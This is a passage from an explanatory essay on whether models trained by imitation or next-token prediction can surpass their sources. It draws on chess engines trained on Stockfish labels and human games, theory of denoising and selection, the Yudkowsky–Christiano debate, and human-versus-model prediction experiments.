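The second check is where the labels came from. They came from Stockfish, a program that searches for winning lines. People wrote its search procedure. According to Ruoss and colleagues, its evaluation network learned from the estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. By their account, producing the labels involved no reinforcement learning.

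Reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly to ChessBench's labels, which came from Stockfish 16. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that applied AlphaGo Zero's self-play method to chess. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) reports that Stockfish had started using an evaluation network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish's developers wrote in the announcement of version 14 that this collaboration had helped make its evaluations more accurate. Both statements are about versions older than Stockfish 16, but that version may well have kept some of the benefit.

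AlphaZero and Leela each combine a network with search, but their networks can also play alone. Ruoss and colleagues rated both systems with and without search in their tournament. In the versions without search, the network's predictions of who would win determined the moves.

| Program | Source of the network's training data | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Stockfish's evaluations | 2299 | – |
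| AlphaZero | Self-play | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as labeller | – | – | 2711 |

Search added more than 400 points to each self-play network. Without search, the supervised network was stronger than AlphaZero's and weaker than Leela's. This comparison is weak evidence about whether reward or prediction trains better networks, because the systems differ in too many other ways. AlphaZero's network has about a tenth as many parameters as the supervised one, and Leela's developers have tuned their design for chess.

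*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a new network on a fixed set of games that Leela had played against itself during a reinforcement learning run in April 2024. The network learned to predict how much of the search had gone to each possible move, and who won. Because the games were fixed, this training was supervised prediction, even though the data came from reinforcement learning.

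The new network had a rating of 2374 when it played its most probable move without search, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network. It used about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Choosing moves by their predicted value raised its rating to 2466. Part of the gain came from a design that treats each square of the board as a separate input and adapts to how chess pieces move.

Monroe and colleagues say that the new network surpassed the model that generated its data. This falls short of transcendence, because the demonstrator was the older network combined with search, and the new network is also almost twice as large. Training on recorded self-play is an established practice at Leela. *On the Road to Perfection* (2021) says that the project already had one series of networks that learned by self-play and another that learned from the first series' games. The second series was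 stronger and played in tournaments. More recently, Leela combined search with networks trained in the same way as Monroe and colleagues' to win three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

A network that learns from game results can also avoid some of an engine's mistakes. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as the equivalent of seven pawns in its own favor. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a draw a probability of 76% and found the only move that secured it. The training labels may explain the difference. Games with fortresses end in draws, and a network trained on results can learn this, whereas one trained on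 Stockfish's evaluations would learn Stockfish's error. But the researchers chose this position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the network is right when Stockfish is wrong.

### Does this show that agency is unnecessary?

The non-necessity claim covers both outcome-directed training and agency, and the chess evidence is stronger on the first than on the second.

The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues received no reward, and its predictions had no effect on Stockfish's labels. A strong labeller doesn't need reward training either. Deep Blue, which beat the reigning world champion in 1997, used search and evaluation methods that people designed by hand. A network could therefore, in principle, learn superhuman chess from a program like Deep Blue without outcome-directed training at any stage.

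Deep Blue and Stockfish both choose moves for where they lead. This is agency within the game, as defined earlier, and it makes the labels better than human judgement. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method needs a strong "oracle" to supply the labels and probably won't do much better than that oracle. Copying an engine that searches therefore doesn't show that a system could have reached this level with no search anywhere in its history. The chess labels differ in this respect from labels obtained by measurement.

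It is also debatable whether the student lacks agency. It estimates each move's chance of eventually winning the game and plays the move with the highest. That is choosing an action for its expected result, even though the network doesn't explicitly work through the moves in between. The imitator is a clearer example of a player without agency, since it simply picks the move that Stockfish would most likely have chosen, but it is also the weakest of the three. (Either network might still look ahead internally, which its training method alone can't settle.)

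Chess therefore supports the claim that superhuman play doesn't require training on reward, and most of that support comes from Deep Blue. It gives little support to the claim that agency is unnecessary. The student adds evidence that a model can keep much of the benefit of an engine's search without searching.

### Unfamiliar positions

Memorising Stockfish's evaluations can't alone explain the results on ChessBench, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. The largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions were in the training data. To solve a puzzle, the network had to find every move of the solution.

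It is harder to tell how far the learning extends beyond standard chess. Chess960 keeps the rules and the goal but shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' main networks was rated 2054 against bots in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960.

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) separated knowledge of the rules from knowledge of strategy. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best moves. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, and allowed it to make illegal moves.

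| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a player starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned general rules for how pieces move, since it almost always moved legally on boards unlike any it had seen. It was much less reliable at choosing good moves. The low match in Chess960 starting positions overstates this weakness, because many opening moves are about equally good, but the network also did worse in full games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it scored 15% against similar opponents.

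On Lichess, however, its ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, rely on familiar patterns and lose some of their advantage when the pieces start in unusual places, while Stockfish searches as usual. The two ratings also come from different mixes of opponents, since the network played against people in 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its standard games. The network was also fairly weak, and a stronger one might adapt better. It predicted only the best move and processed about a sixteenth as many training examples as Ruoss and colleagues' largest network did.

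Tang (2026) argues in *Generalization or Memorization* that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. A small network trained on 13 million puzzle positions found the right move in 81.7% of positions from checkmate puzzles. A version trained only on games between copies of Stockfish found it in 2.2%, and most of its moves were illegal. But that version was trained on only 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of position from the effect of the amount of data. Networks trained on ChessBench, which also takes its positions from ordinary games, solve most puzzles, but ChessBench has nearly 10,000 times as many positions as Tang's smaller set.

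## Chess learned from weaker human players

Decades before anyone trained a chess network on human games, psychologists knew that a copy of an expert can do better than the expert. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg reported that simple formulas fitted to clinical psychologists' diagnoses tended to be more accurate than the psychologists, even though he had not used the patients' true diagnoses to fit them. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping. Robyn Dawes discussed Goldberg's and similar findings in 1979.

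The usual explanation is that the formula drops the expert's inconsistency. Suppose an expert has a rule that would give the judgement $m$, but tiredness or distraction adds a random error, so that the actual judgement is $J = m + \varepsilon$. If $T$ is the truth and $\varepsilon$ averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the patient, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(J-T)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(m-T)^2] + \sigma^2.$$

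If the rule has a mean squared error of 9 and the inconsistency has a variance of 16, the expert's error is 25 and the formula's is 9. This works only if the expert's departures from the rule are noise. If the expert sometimes departs from it because of something the formula leaves out, such as how a patient speaks, the formula loses some of the expert's knowledge.

Chess players are inconsistent too. A club player who usually sees threats to the queen will sometimes miss one. Several networks have learned chess only by predicting the moves of ordinary players, with no engine labels, and some play better than every player they learned from.

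### From an average to a vote

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits a perfect imitator at temperature 1 to the average of its demonstrators' scores. Transcendence, or outscoring every demonstrator, therefore depends here on the majority vote that a low temperature produces. At temperature $\tau$, a model that has learned the probabilities $p(y)$ plays move $y$ with probability

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

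Suppose that in some position the players choose the right move 40% of the time and three wrong moves 20% of the time each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the right move gets $0.16/(0.16 + 3\times 0.04)$, or about 57%. Now suppose the players still find the right move 40% of the time but make the same tempting mistake the other 60%. The table shows how often the model plays the right move in each case.

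| Temperature | Three scattered mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote removes errors only when players make different ones. When most players make the same error in a position, the model makes it every time, so it does worse there than the average player.

The vote can also select a move that none of the demonstrators usually plays. Suppose two players each play the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, different for each player. A low-temperature imitator of either player alone would always make that player's mistake. In the pooled data, the right move has 40% and each mistake has 30%, so a low-temperature imitator of both would always play the right move.

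Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms its best demonstrator at every low enough temperature if and only if always playing the most probable move does. They also prove that this condition holds in two idealised cases. In the first, a single demonstrator plays perfectly except for some moves picked at random, which is close to the psychologists' case. In the second, each demonstrator plays perfectly in some kinds of position and at random in the rest. For example, if five players each understand a different fifth of all positions, and every position has 30 legal moves, the right move gets a probability of $\tfrac15 + \tfrac45\times\tfrac1{30}$, or about 23%, and every other move gets less than 3%. The low-temperature model therefore plays the right move in every position, although each player does so only about 23% of the time.

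### Three models and three rating caps

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, where about a billion were played between January and October 2023. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on games between players rated under a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Lichess rates players with Glicko-2, which is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The average player there is rated about 1500.

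The models, called ChessFormers (a different design from Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer), learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each record ends with the result of the game, so a model can't use the result to predict the moves.

Each model then played 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to write a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. At temperature 1, none of the models exceeded its cap, as the theorem predicts.

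These are large gains. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 76 points in 100 games against a player rated 1300, and about 95 against one rated 1000.

An earlier network, Maia 1, had already shown the same effect. The Maia networks learn to predict the moves of human players, and each of the original ones imitates players within a narrow range of ratings. In a blog post about their study, Zhang and colleagues say their main inspiration was Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently plays at about 1500. Maia 1 is a different kind of network and takes the board position as input, so the effect doesn't depend on the ChessFormers' unusual way of playing from written records.

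Maia's designers wanted it to imitate people accurately rather than play strongly, and their results show how much human moves vary. In a test on 884,049 positions from Lichess games, Monroe and colleagues found that the original Maia networks predicted 51.6% of the players' moves. Their Maia-3, which also takes both players' ratings and the previous positions as input, predicted 57.1%. Even the best predictor therefore missed more than two moves in five. Some of the missed moves are choices between equally good options, but others are lapses that a vote can remove.

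### Where the gain comes from

Weak players often play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Zhang and colleagues tested whether low temperature helps by preventing blunders. They had the model with a cap of 1000 play 100 games at near-zero temperature against the weakest of the three Stockfish versions. In each position, they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

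Low temperature raised the average chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was more than 5 points in some positions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that relatively few positions account for most of the improvement. The model's moves also matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

Small gains of this kind can change the result of a game. Suppose a game has ten critical moments, each with one right move that weak players find 70% of the time. A weak player's chance of finding all ten is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A model that always plays the most popular move among these players gets all ten right.

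The comparison with a vote is inexact for two reasons. First, almost every position after about move 15 is new, so there are no recorded choices to count. The network has to estimate from similar positions what players would do, and part of its strength may come from how well it does this. Second, the network writes its moves one character at a time, so it can miss the most popular move. If it gives e4 a probability of 35%, Nf3 33% and Nc3 32%, the most probable first character is N, at 65%, and at near-zero temperature it plays Nf3 instead of e4.

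### Why the strongest players gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. On this account, 1500-rated players share gaps in their knowledge that a vote among them can't fill.

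To measure diversity, they sampled a million games from each dataset and looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times. For each position they calculated how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

where $n$ is the number of legal moves. $H$ is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all moves are equally popular. The average was highest in the games with a cap of 1000 and lowest in those with a cap of 1500, as the explanation predicts.

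This is limited support, because it rests on three datasets and the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the result. Also, positions that occur more than 100 times are mostly from openings, where stronger players agree because they have learned the same standard moves. Their agreement there is weak evidence about whether they make the same mistakes or different ones later in the game.

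A simulation gives clearer evidence for the mechanism. Five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels outperformed the best expert when the distortions were large and the model's sampling temperature was low. Diversity among experts can therefore let a model outperform them, but the simulation can't show that this happened in the chess experiment.

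The ChessFormer's size and lack of a board probably don't explain why it didn't get much beyond 1500. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network with 210 million parameters on players rated 1800 and above, and had it play 200 games against the ChessFormer with a cap of 1500. The ChessFormer won 7, drew 30 and lost 163, which put it 363 rating points behind. Chess-GPT, another network with about 50 million parameters that learned from written records, was only 166 points behind the same opponent, so it played about 200 points better than the ChessFormer. It learned from games without a rating cap, according to *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026).

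When the demonstrators are strong enough, a network's own ability still limits how well it plays. Frisoni and colleagues trained copies of Chess-GPT further on the games of ten grandmasters, rated about 2800 on average. The best copy trained on a single grandmaster's games scored only 66% against the weakest version of Stockfish, rated about 1320. Some of the losses came from illegal moves, which ended the game at once. When restricted to legal moves, the five strongest copies scored 76% to 79%, still far below what a grandmaster would score.

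Badanin found that closer imitation can reduce strength. He trained one version of his network further on the games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. It became better at predicting Nakamura's moves, but its rating against a weakened Stockfish fell from 1890 to 1850. The network may have learned Nakamura's preferences without learning the calculation that makes them work.

### How far to trust the ratings

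The claim of transcendence depends on comparing ratings from different sources. The caps are ratings that people earned mostly against other people, while the models' ratings come from 300 games against a single engine at three strengths. Zhang and colleagues estimated the engine's ratings from several hundred games against Maia networks, with uncertainties of 45 to 59 points.

A weakened Stockfish is also not much like a weak person. Frisoni and colleagues explain that it may search far ahead but then deliberately pick a worse move some of the time. A model could be better or worse at exploiting these mistakes than at exploiting human ones. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations was rated almost 600 points differently against people than against bots, which shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. Frisoni and colleagues found that only five of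 the 13 papers they surveyed on chess language models estimated a rating. No two of the five used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games, so their ratings can't be compared.

The gain of the model capped at 1000 is much larger than the stated uncertainties, even at the lower figure of about 1450 that the paper gives in one place. The 200-point gain of the model capped at 1300 is less certain. The rule about illegal moves put both models at a disadvantage, since the people they imitated never had to remember the board from a written list of moves. The rating of Maia 1, a separate network, also supports the result. Neither Badanin nor Frisoni and colleagues replicated the main result, because they reused the ChessFormers instead of training new models under rating caps. A direct test would have rating-capped models play a few thousand games against people rated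 near the cap.

### Selection and generalisation

People often share misconceptions, and voting can't correct those. Abreu and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways in which an imitator can transcend its demonstrators:

- **Denoising:** the demonstrators all answer the same questions, and a vote removes their scattered errors.
- **Selection:** the demonstrators know about different subjects and write mostly about what they know, so the model gives a specialist's answer on each subject.
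- **Generalisation:** no demonstrator knows the answer, but it follows from facts that different demonstrators know.

They tested each on an invented world. They took a network of facts about real people and places, replaced the names with fictional ones, and created artificial experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones. The experts wrote simple sentences stating their beliefs. The researchers trained a language model on these sentences and checked how many of the true facts it could complete.

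In the denoising test, each expert was right about a given fact with a fixed probability, and the experts erred independently. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model was right about more than 80% of them at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the true answer while the other 80 spread their answers over many names, so the true answer is usually the most common one.

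Selection doesn't need a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 20% of questions about codes, a cryptographer does the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each person scores 55%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about codes, a perfect imitator of that text at temperature 1 scores $0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 76\%$. If each writes half of the text on both subjects, the imitator scores 55%. If the lawyer writes only 20% of the text about law and the cryptographer only 20% of the text about codes, it scores 34%.

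For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can transcend only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the score that $a$'s answers to question $x$ earn on average, and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the answer to $x$ in the data. In other words, the person who knows more about a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

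In the selection test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all facts, mostly in a few areas. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how closely the experts kept to those areas when writing. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knows 5% of the facts in an area writes about 5% of them. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the same expert writes about $0.8\times 0.05 + 0.2 = 24\%$ of them. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and it did better as $\alpha$ rose. From the description, each expert's false beliefs still seem to have been generated separately. If so, the test shows that it helps when experts write about what they know, but not that selection overcomes misconceptions that everyone shares.

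Generalisation was much harder. The model had to complete two-step facts, such as the mayor of the town where a painter was born, when one expert knew the birthplace and another knew the mayor. It had learned nearly all the single facts, and its training data included 80,000 examples of two-step facts that lay within one expert's knowledge. It still correctly answered only 34% of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Varying the wording of the training sentences raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, it scored more than 60%, because each step then required only one expert's knowledge.

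Chess games leave less room for selection than text does, because a player has to move even in positions he doesn't understand, while a writer can avoid unfamiliar subjects. Players do choose openings they know, so selection may help a little at the start of a game.

### When the imitator does worse

Cunningham models mathematically when an imitator does better or worse than the people it imitates. Each question in his model has several features, each +1 or −1, and its true answer is a weighted sum of them. The weights are fixed, and nobody can see them. People estimate the weights from the answers they have observed, and if several sets of weights fit, they choose the smallest. A computer then learns in the same way from what the people write down.

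Suppose the true weights are 5, 2 and 1. Ann has seen that the question (1, 1, 1) has the answer 8 and that (1, −1, 1) has the answer 4. She can work out that the second weight is 2, but knows only that the other two add up to 6, so she assumes 3 for each. Ben has seen the answer 8 to (1, 1, 1) and the answer 6 to (1, 1, −1). He can work out that the third weight is 1, and assumes 3.5 for each of the others. On a new question, (1, −1, −1), Ann answers −2 and Ben answers −1, but the true answer is $5-2-1 = 2$.

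Averaging their answers gives −1.5, which is wrong. But if Ann and Ben have written down everything they observed, the computer has three equations for three weights, so it can find all the weights and give the correct answer, 2. This is generalisation in Abreu and colleagues' sense, because neither person could have answered the question.

The result changes if Ann and Ben write down answers to every possible question, including those where they are guessing. Cunningham conjectures that the computer then learns the average of their weights, which here is 3.25, 2.75 and 2. For (1, −1, 1), it answers 2.5, the average of Ann's answer and Ben's guess. This is worse than Ann's own answer, because she has seen that the correct answer is 4.

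When the computer learns from only one person, Ann, who writes down all her observations and makes no random errors, it answers exactly as she would. If she writes down only some of her observations, it generally does worse than she does on questions outside its training data. Cunningham's model predicts that imitators outperform people if people make random errors, or if different people record different things that they know, but it doesn't predict that imitators usually win.

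In the case where the computer answers a question that nobody else could, Ann and Ben had recorded observations, so their answers are measured labels. Chess moves, by contrast, are players' judgements about what to do, and many are guesses. The ChessFormers are therefore closer to the case in which everyone answers every question, where an imitator gains mainly by removing noise.

### How far voting can go

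The ChessFormers are counterexamples to the imitation ceiling as a general rule, but they don't reach superhuman play. The best ones play about as well as an average Lichess player. Zhang and colleagues are careful about what this implies for more powerful systems, writing that denoising "does not offer any evidence" that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

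This limit comes from the voting mechanism, which can only choose moves that the network predicts players will make fairly often. If a position requires a sacrifice that almost no player at that level would consider, the network gives it a low probability, and lowering the temperature makes it even less likely. The model's remaining errors are the ones the players share, and adding more games by similar players doesn't correct them.

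Training a second model on games that the first one played at near-zero temperature wouldn't help either. The first model nearly always plays the same move in the same position, so its remaining mistakes are consistent and a majority vote can't average them out. Further progress would need new information, such as the games of players with different weaknesses, an engine's evaluations or the results of the model's own games.

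## Predicting text written by people

Written text, unlike a list of chess moves, contains a lot of information that doesn't come from the writers' choices. Some of it records observations, like the sightings of Venus in Cunningham's example. Human text therefore mixes several kinds of label.

| Text | What determines the next word | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| A joke or an opinion | The writer's choice | Human |
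| A laboratory result, a share price, a patient's temperature | Something the writer observed | Measured |
| An error message, a table of computed values | A program | Engine |
| A finished proof, an essay after five drafts | The writer's choice after long work | Human, but better than the writer's first attempt |

The newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example of the second kind, credited there to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are treating a new disease that none of them understands. One writes that a bat farmer came in with a cough, and later adds that the farmer developed a fever. The doctor only had to read a thermometer to write "fever", but someone predicting that word would benefit from a theory of the disease. A crude model can also guess it, because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. The essay argues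 that predicting such records more and more accurately eventually requires a model of the disease.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting all the text on the internet keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. (GPTs are the family of language models behind ChatGPT.)

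One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives a number followed by its two prime factors, such as "15347, 103, 149". Whoever made the list could start with the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. This is extremely hard for large primes, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPTs to manage it. A similar list could pair texts with their hashes, which are short codes that are easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse.

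His other examples are closer to ordinary writing:

- The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it.
- A writer may spend hours on a passage, while the model has only a fixed number of computing steps for each word.
- People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person well.

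The pseudonymous writer janus made a related argument in an earlier essay, *Simulators*. *The Limit of Language Models* quotes the essay's main claim, that the best performance in a dataset does not limit what a model can learn from it. The limit is instead "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", meaning the sum of all the recorded performances. In other words, many records together can show how the world works in situations that none of them describes. *The Limit of Language Models* concludes that models trained to predict humanity's text would, in the limit, converge towards general intelligence.

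Yudkowsky objected to calling such models either simulators or imitators. People don't predict how a flint will chip by behaving like a flint, and he thought that predicting a person need not consist mostly of thinking like that person.

### What the argument leaves open

The average prediction loss has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = H(p_{\text{data}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta).$$

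A model's expected loss on text written by people has two parts. The first is the randomness in the text, which no predictor can remove. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The second part would still be large for a model that knew only what a typical person knows, so a better predictor would have a lower loss. The training objective therefore still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level, but this doesn't tell us how far training will actually get.

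Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that a GPT would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but that the difficulty of perfect prediction was little evidence about models far from that limit. He compared prediction to playing rock paper scissors when you receive your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that ignores the message still wins a third of its games, and this doesn't demonstrate any code-breaking ability. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's level at predicting text was probably much easier than reaching human level at what humans do.

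Christiano also asked where a model's useful ability comes from. A model could directly predict how a news story turns out from its knowledge of many similar stories. Or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the story, and use the conclusion. He thought each method was better in some ways, but that copying human reasoning was generally more useful for economically important tasks. If so, much of a model's practical ability depends on methods that people have already written down, even though its training objective doesn't limit it to human performance.

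Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, accepted that predicting internet text can require more than human intelligence, but rejected Yudkowsky's claim that this task is harder than "being an actual human". He argued that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard. Kulveit gave the example of a friend whose work analysing data from the Large Hadron Collider required a good predictive model of particle collisions. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also compares next-token prediction to the way brains learn.

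Kulveit's more important point is that people and models both have limited resources and need to use them where they help most. Trying to predict lottery numbers doesn't make someone able to do it. Similarly, the easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to reproduce the reasoning that causes them, and their random errors may not be worth predicting.

The list of primes shows that learning a rare, difficult skill may reduce a model's average loss only slightly. A model that can't factor a number loses about 330 bits on a 100-digit prime, at about 3.3 bits per digit. If one such line occurs in every ten billion tokens, learning to factor the number would reduce the average loss by about 0.00000003 bits per token. Reducing the loss by 0.001 bits on a word that makes up 1% of the text would lower the average about 300 times as much. Partial progress towards a factoring method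 may also not reduce the loss at all, in which case training would have no signal to reinforce that progress.

In a later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter defended Yudkowsky's argument as being only about whether the objective still favours improvement at human level, not about how low the loss could go. On that reading, Yudkowsky and Kulveit largely agree. Another commenter thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and reward training to prediction. The question still matters for judging what prediction can do alone, and experiments can partly answer it.

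### People and models at next-token prediction

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a game in which they guessed the next token in a passage from a web page. After each guess, the players saw the right answer and went on to the next token. They were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and together they made 18,530 guesses.

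Human players guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller, beat every player. Both models had learned by next-token prediction alone. Practice didn't help the players much. The seven who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar format, since a token can be a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They weren't sure whether this was because people struggled with fragments or because the filter also removed rare names, where models have an advantage over people.

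The accuracy of a model's top guess also measures only part of what it learns, because training rewards good probabilities for every possible token. The standard measure of these probabilities is perplexity, $2^L$, where $L$ is the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated them from comparisons. Another 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2, and judged how likely each was to be real. If $h(x|c)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$ after passage $c$, then the probability of the real token $y$ is

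$$h(y|c) = \left(\sum_x \frac{h(x|c)}{h(y|c)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose that only three words are possible, the real one is "dog", and a player considers "cat" twice as likely as "dog" and "fox" just as likely as "dog". The ratios for "dog", "cat" and "fox" are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, so the player gives "dog" a probability of 25%. With a full vocabulary, the researchers used only a small sample of alternatives, most of them likely words, and weighted the answers to correct for the sampling.

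People again did worse than the small GPT-2. This result is less reliable than the first, because it covers only 120 passages and some players found the scoring confusing. One overconfident answer can also raise perplexity a lot, and Shlegeris and colleagues think people's perplexity was high partly because they find it hard to state probabilities.

They also criticised an earlier claim that people had a perplexity of about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Earlier researchers had arrived at the figure of 12 by taking people's ratings of how human various sentences sounded and extrapolating far beyond the models they tested. An earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues agrees better with the guessing game. On a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

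### What makes the models better

Later research on reading supports the finding that models predict text better than people. People tend to read a word more slowly when they don't expect it, so reading times give some information about their predictions. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) compares these times with the probabilities that language models give to each word. Until around 2022, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Among more recent models, the better predictors match them worse, because they give high probabilities to words that surprise human readers.

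Oh and Linzen attribute this largely to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas the language model Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore more likely than a person to have learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It also has near-perfect access to everything earlier in the text. When a passage appears twice, models predict the second copy almost perfectly, while people don't.

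The evidence that factual memory contributes to the models' advantage is mostly correlational. Larger models are especially good at predicting names, and models that learned from less text match human readers better. If this explanation is right, much of the advantage comes from knowing many facts that some people already know. The model combines facts written down by experts in different subjects, which is selection in Abreu and colleagues' sense and doesn't require discovering new ones.

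Guessing games may also underestimate how well people predict text. Psychologists often use the cloze task, in which people complete a sentence such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...", an example from *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026). They estimate a word's probability from the share of people who give it. With 41 participants, the smallest possible share above zero is 2.4%, so the test can't distinguish a word with a 0.1% chance from one with no chance. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found that language models' probabilities predict reading effort better than cloze answers do. They found evidence that the models benefit from finer resolution, from distinguishing words with similar meanings, and from giving rare words accurate probabilities. So people may have more detailed expectations than their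 guesses reveal, though Nair and Oh say that testing this will take new experiments.

Models also process some sentences differently from people. In "The old man the boat", readers usually take "man" as a noun and have to start again when they realise it is a verb. Oh and Linzen report that models predict only mild difficulty with such sentences, possibly because they can keep several interpretations in memory. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes this failure as consistent across models of different sizes and designs. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that good predictors of human text would not think the way humans do.

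### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting the result of a recent experiment is a better test of whether models can go beyond facts people have already written down. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced the BrainBench benchmark to test this. Each question gives two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Both have the same background and method, but one has the real finding and the other an altered finding. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. For the models, the researchers counted the version with lower perplexity as the choice, rather than asking for a written answer.

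The models were right more often than the experts, and BrainGPT, a model the researchers had tuned on neuroscience literature, did better still. Models were more likely to be right when the difference in perplexity was large, so this difference worked as a measure of confidence.

The correct answers are measured labels, because the experiments determined them, and the scoring uses only the model's predictions. However, many public language models go through reward training after they learn to predict text, so the comparison is clean evidence for prediction alone only for models that had no reward training. Tuning on scientific papers, as with BrainGPT, gives a model more text to learn from and doesn't require a reward.

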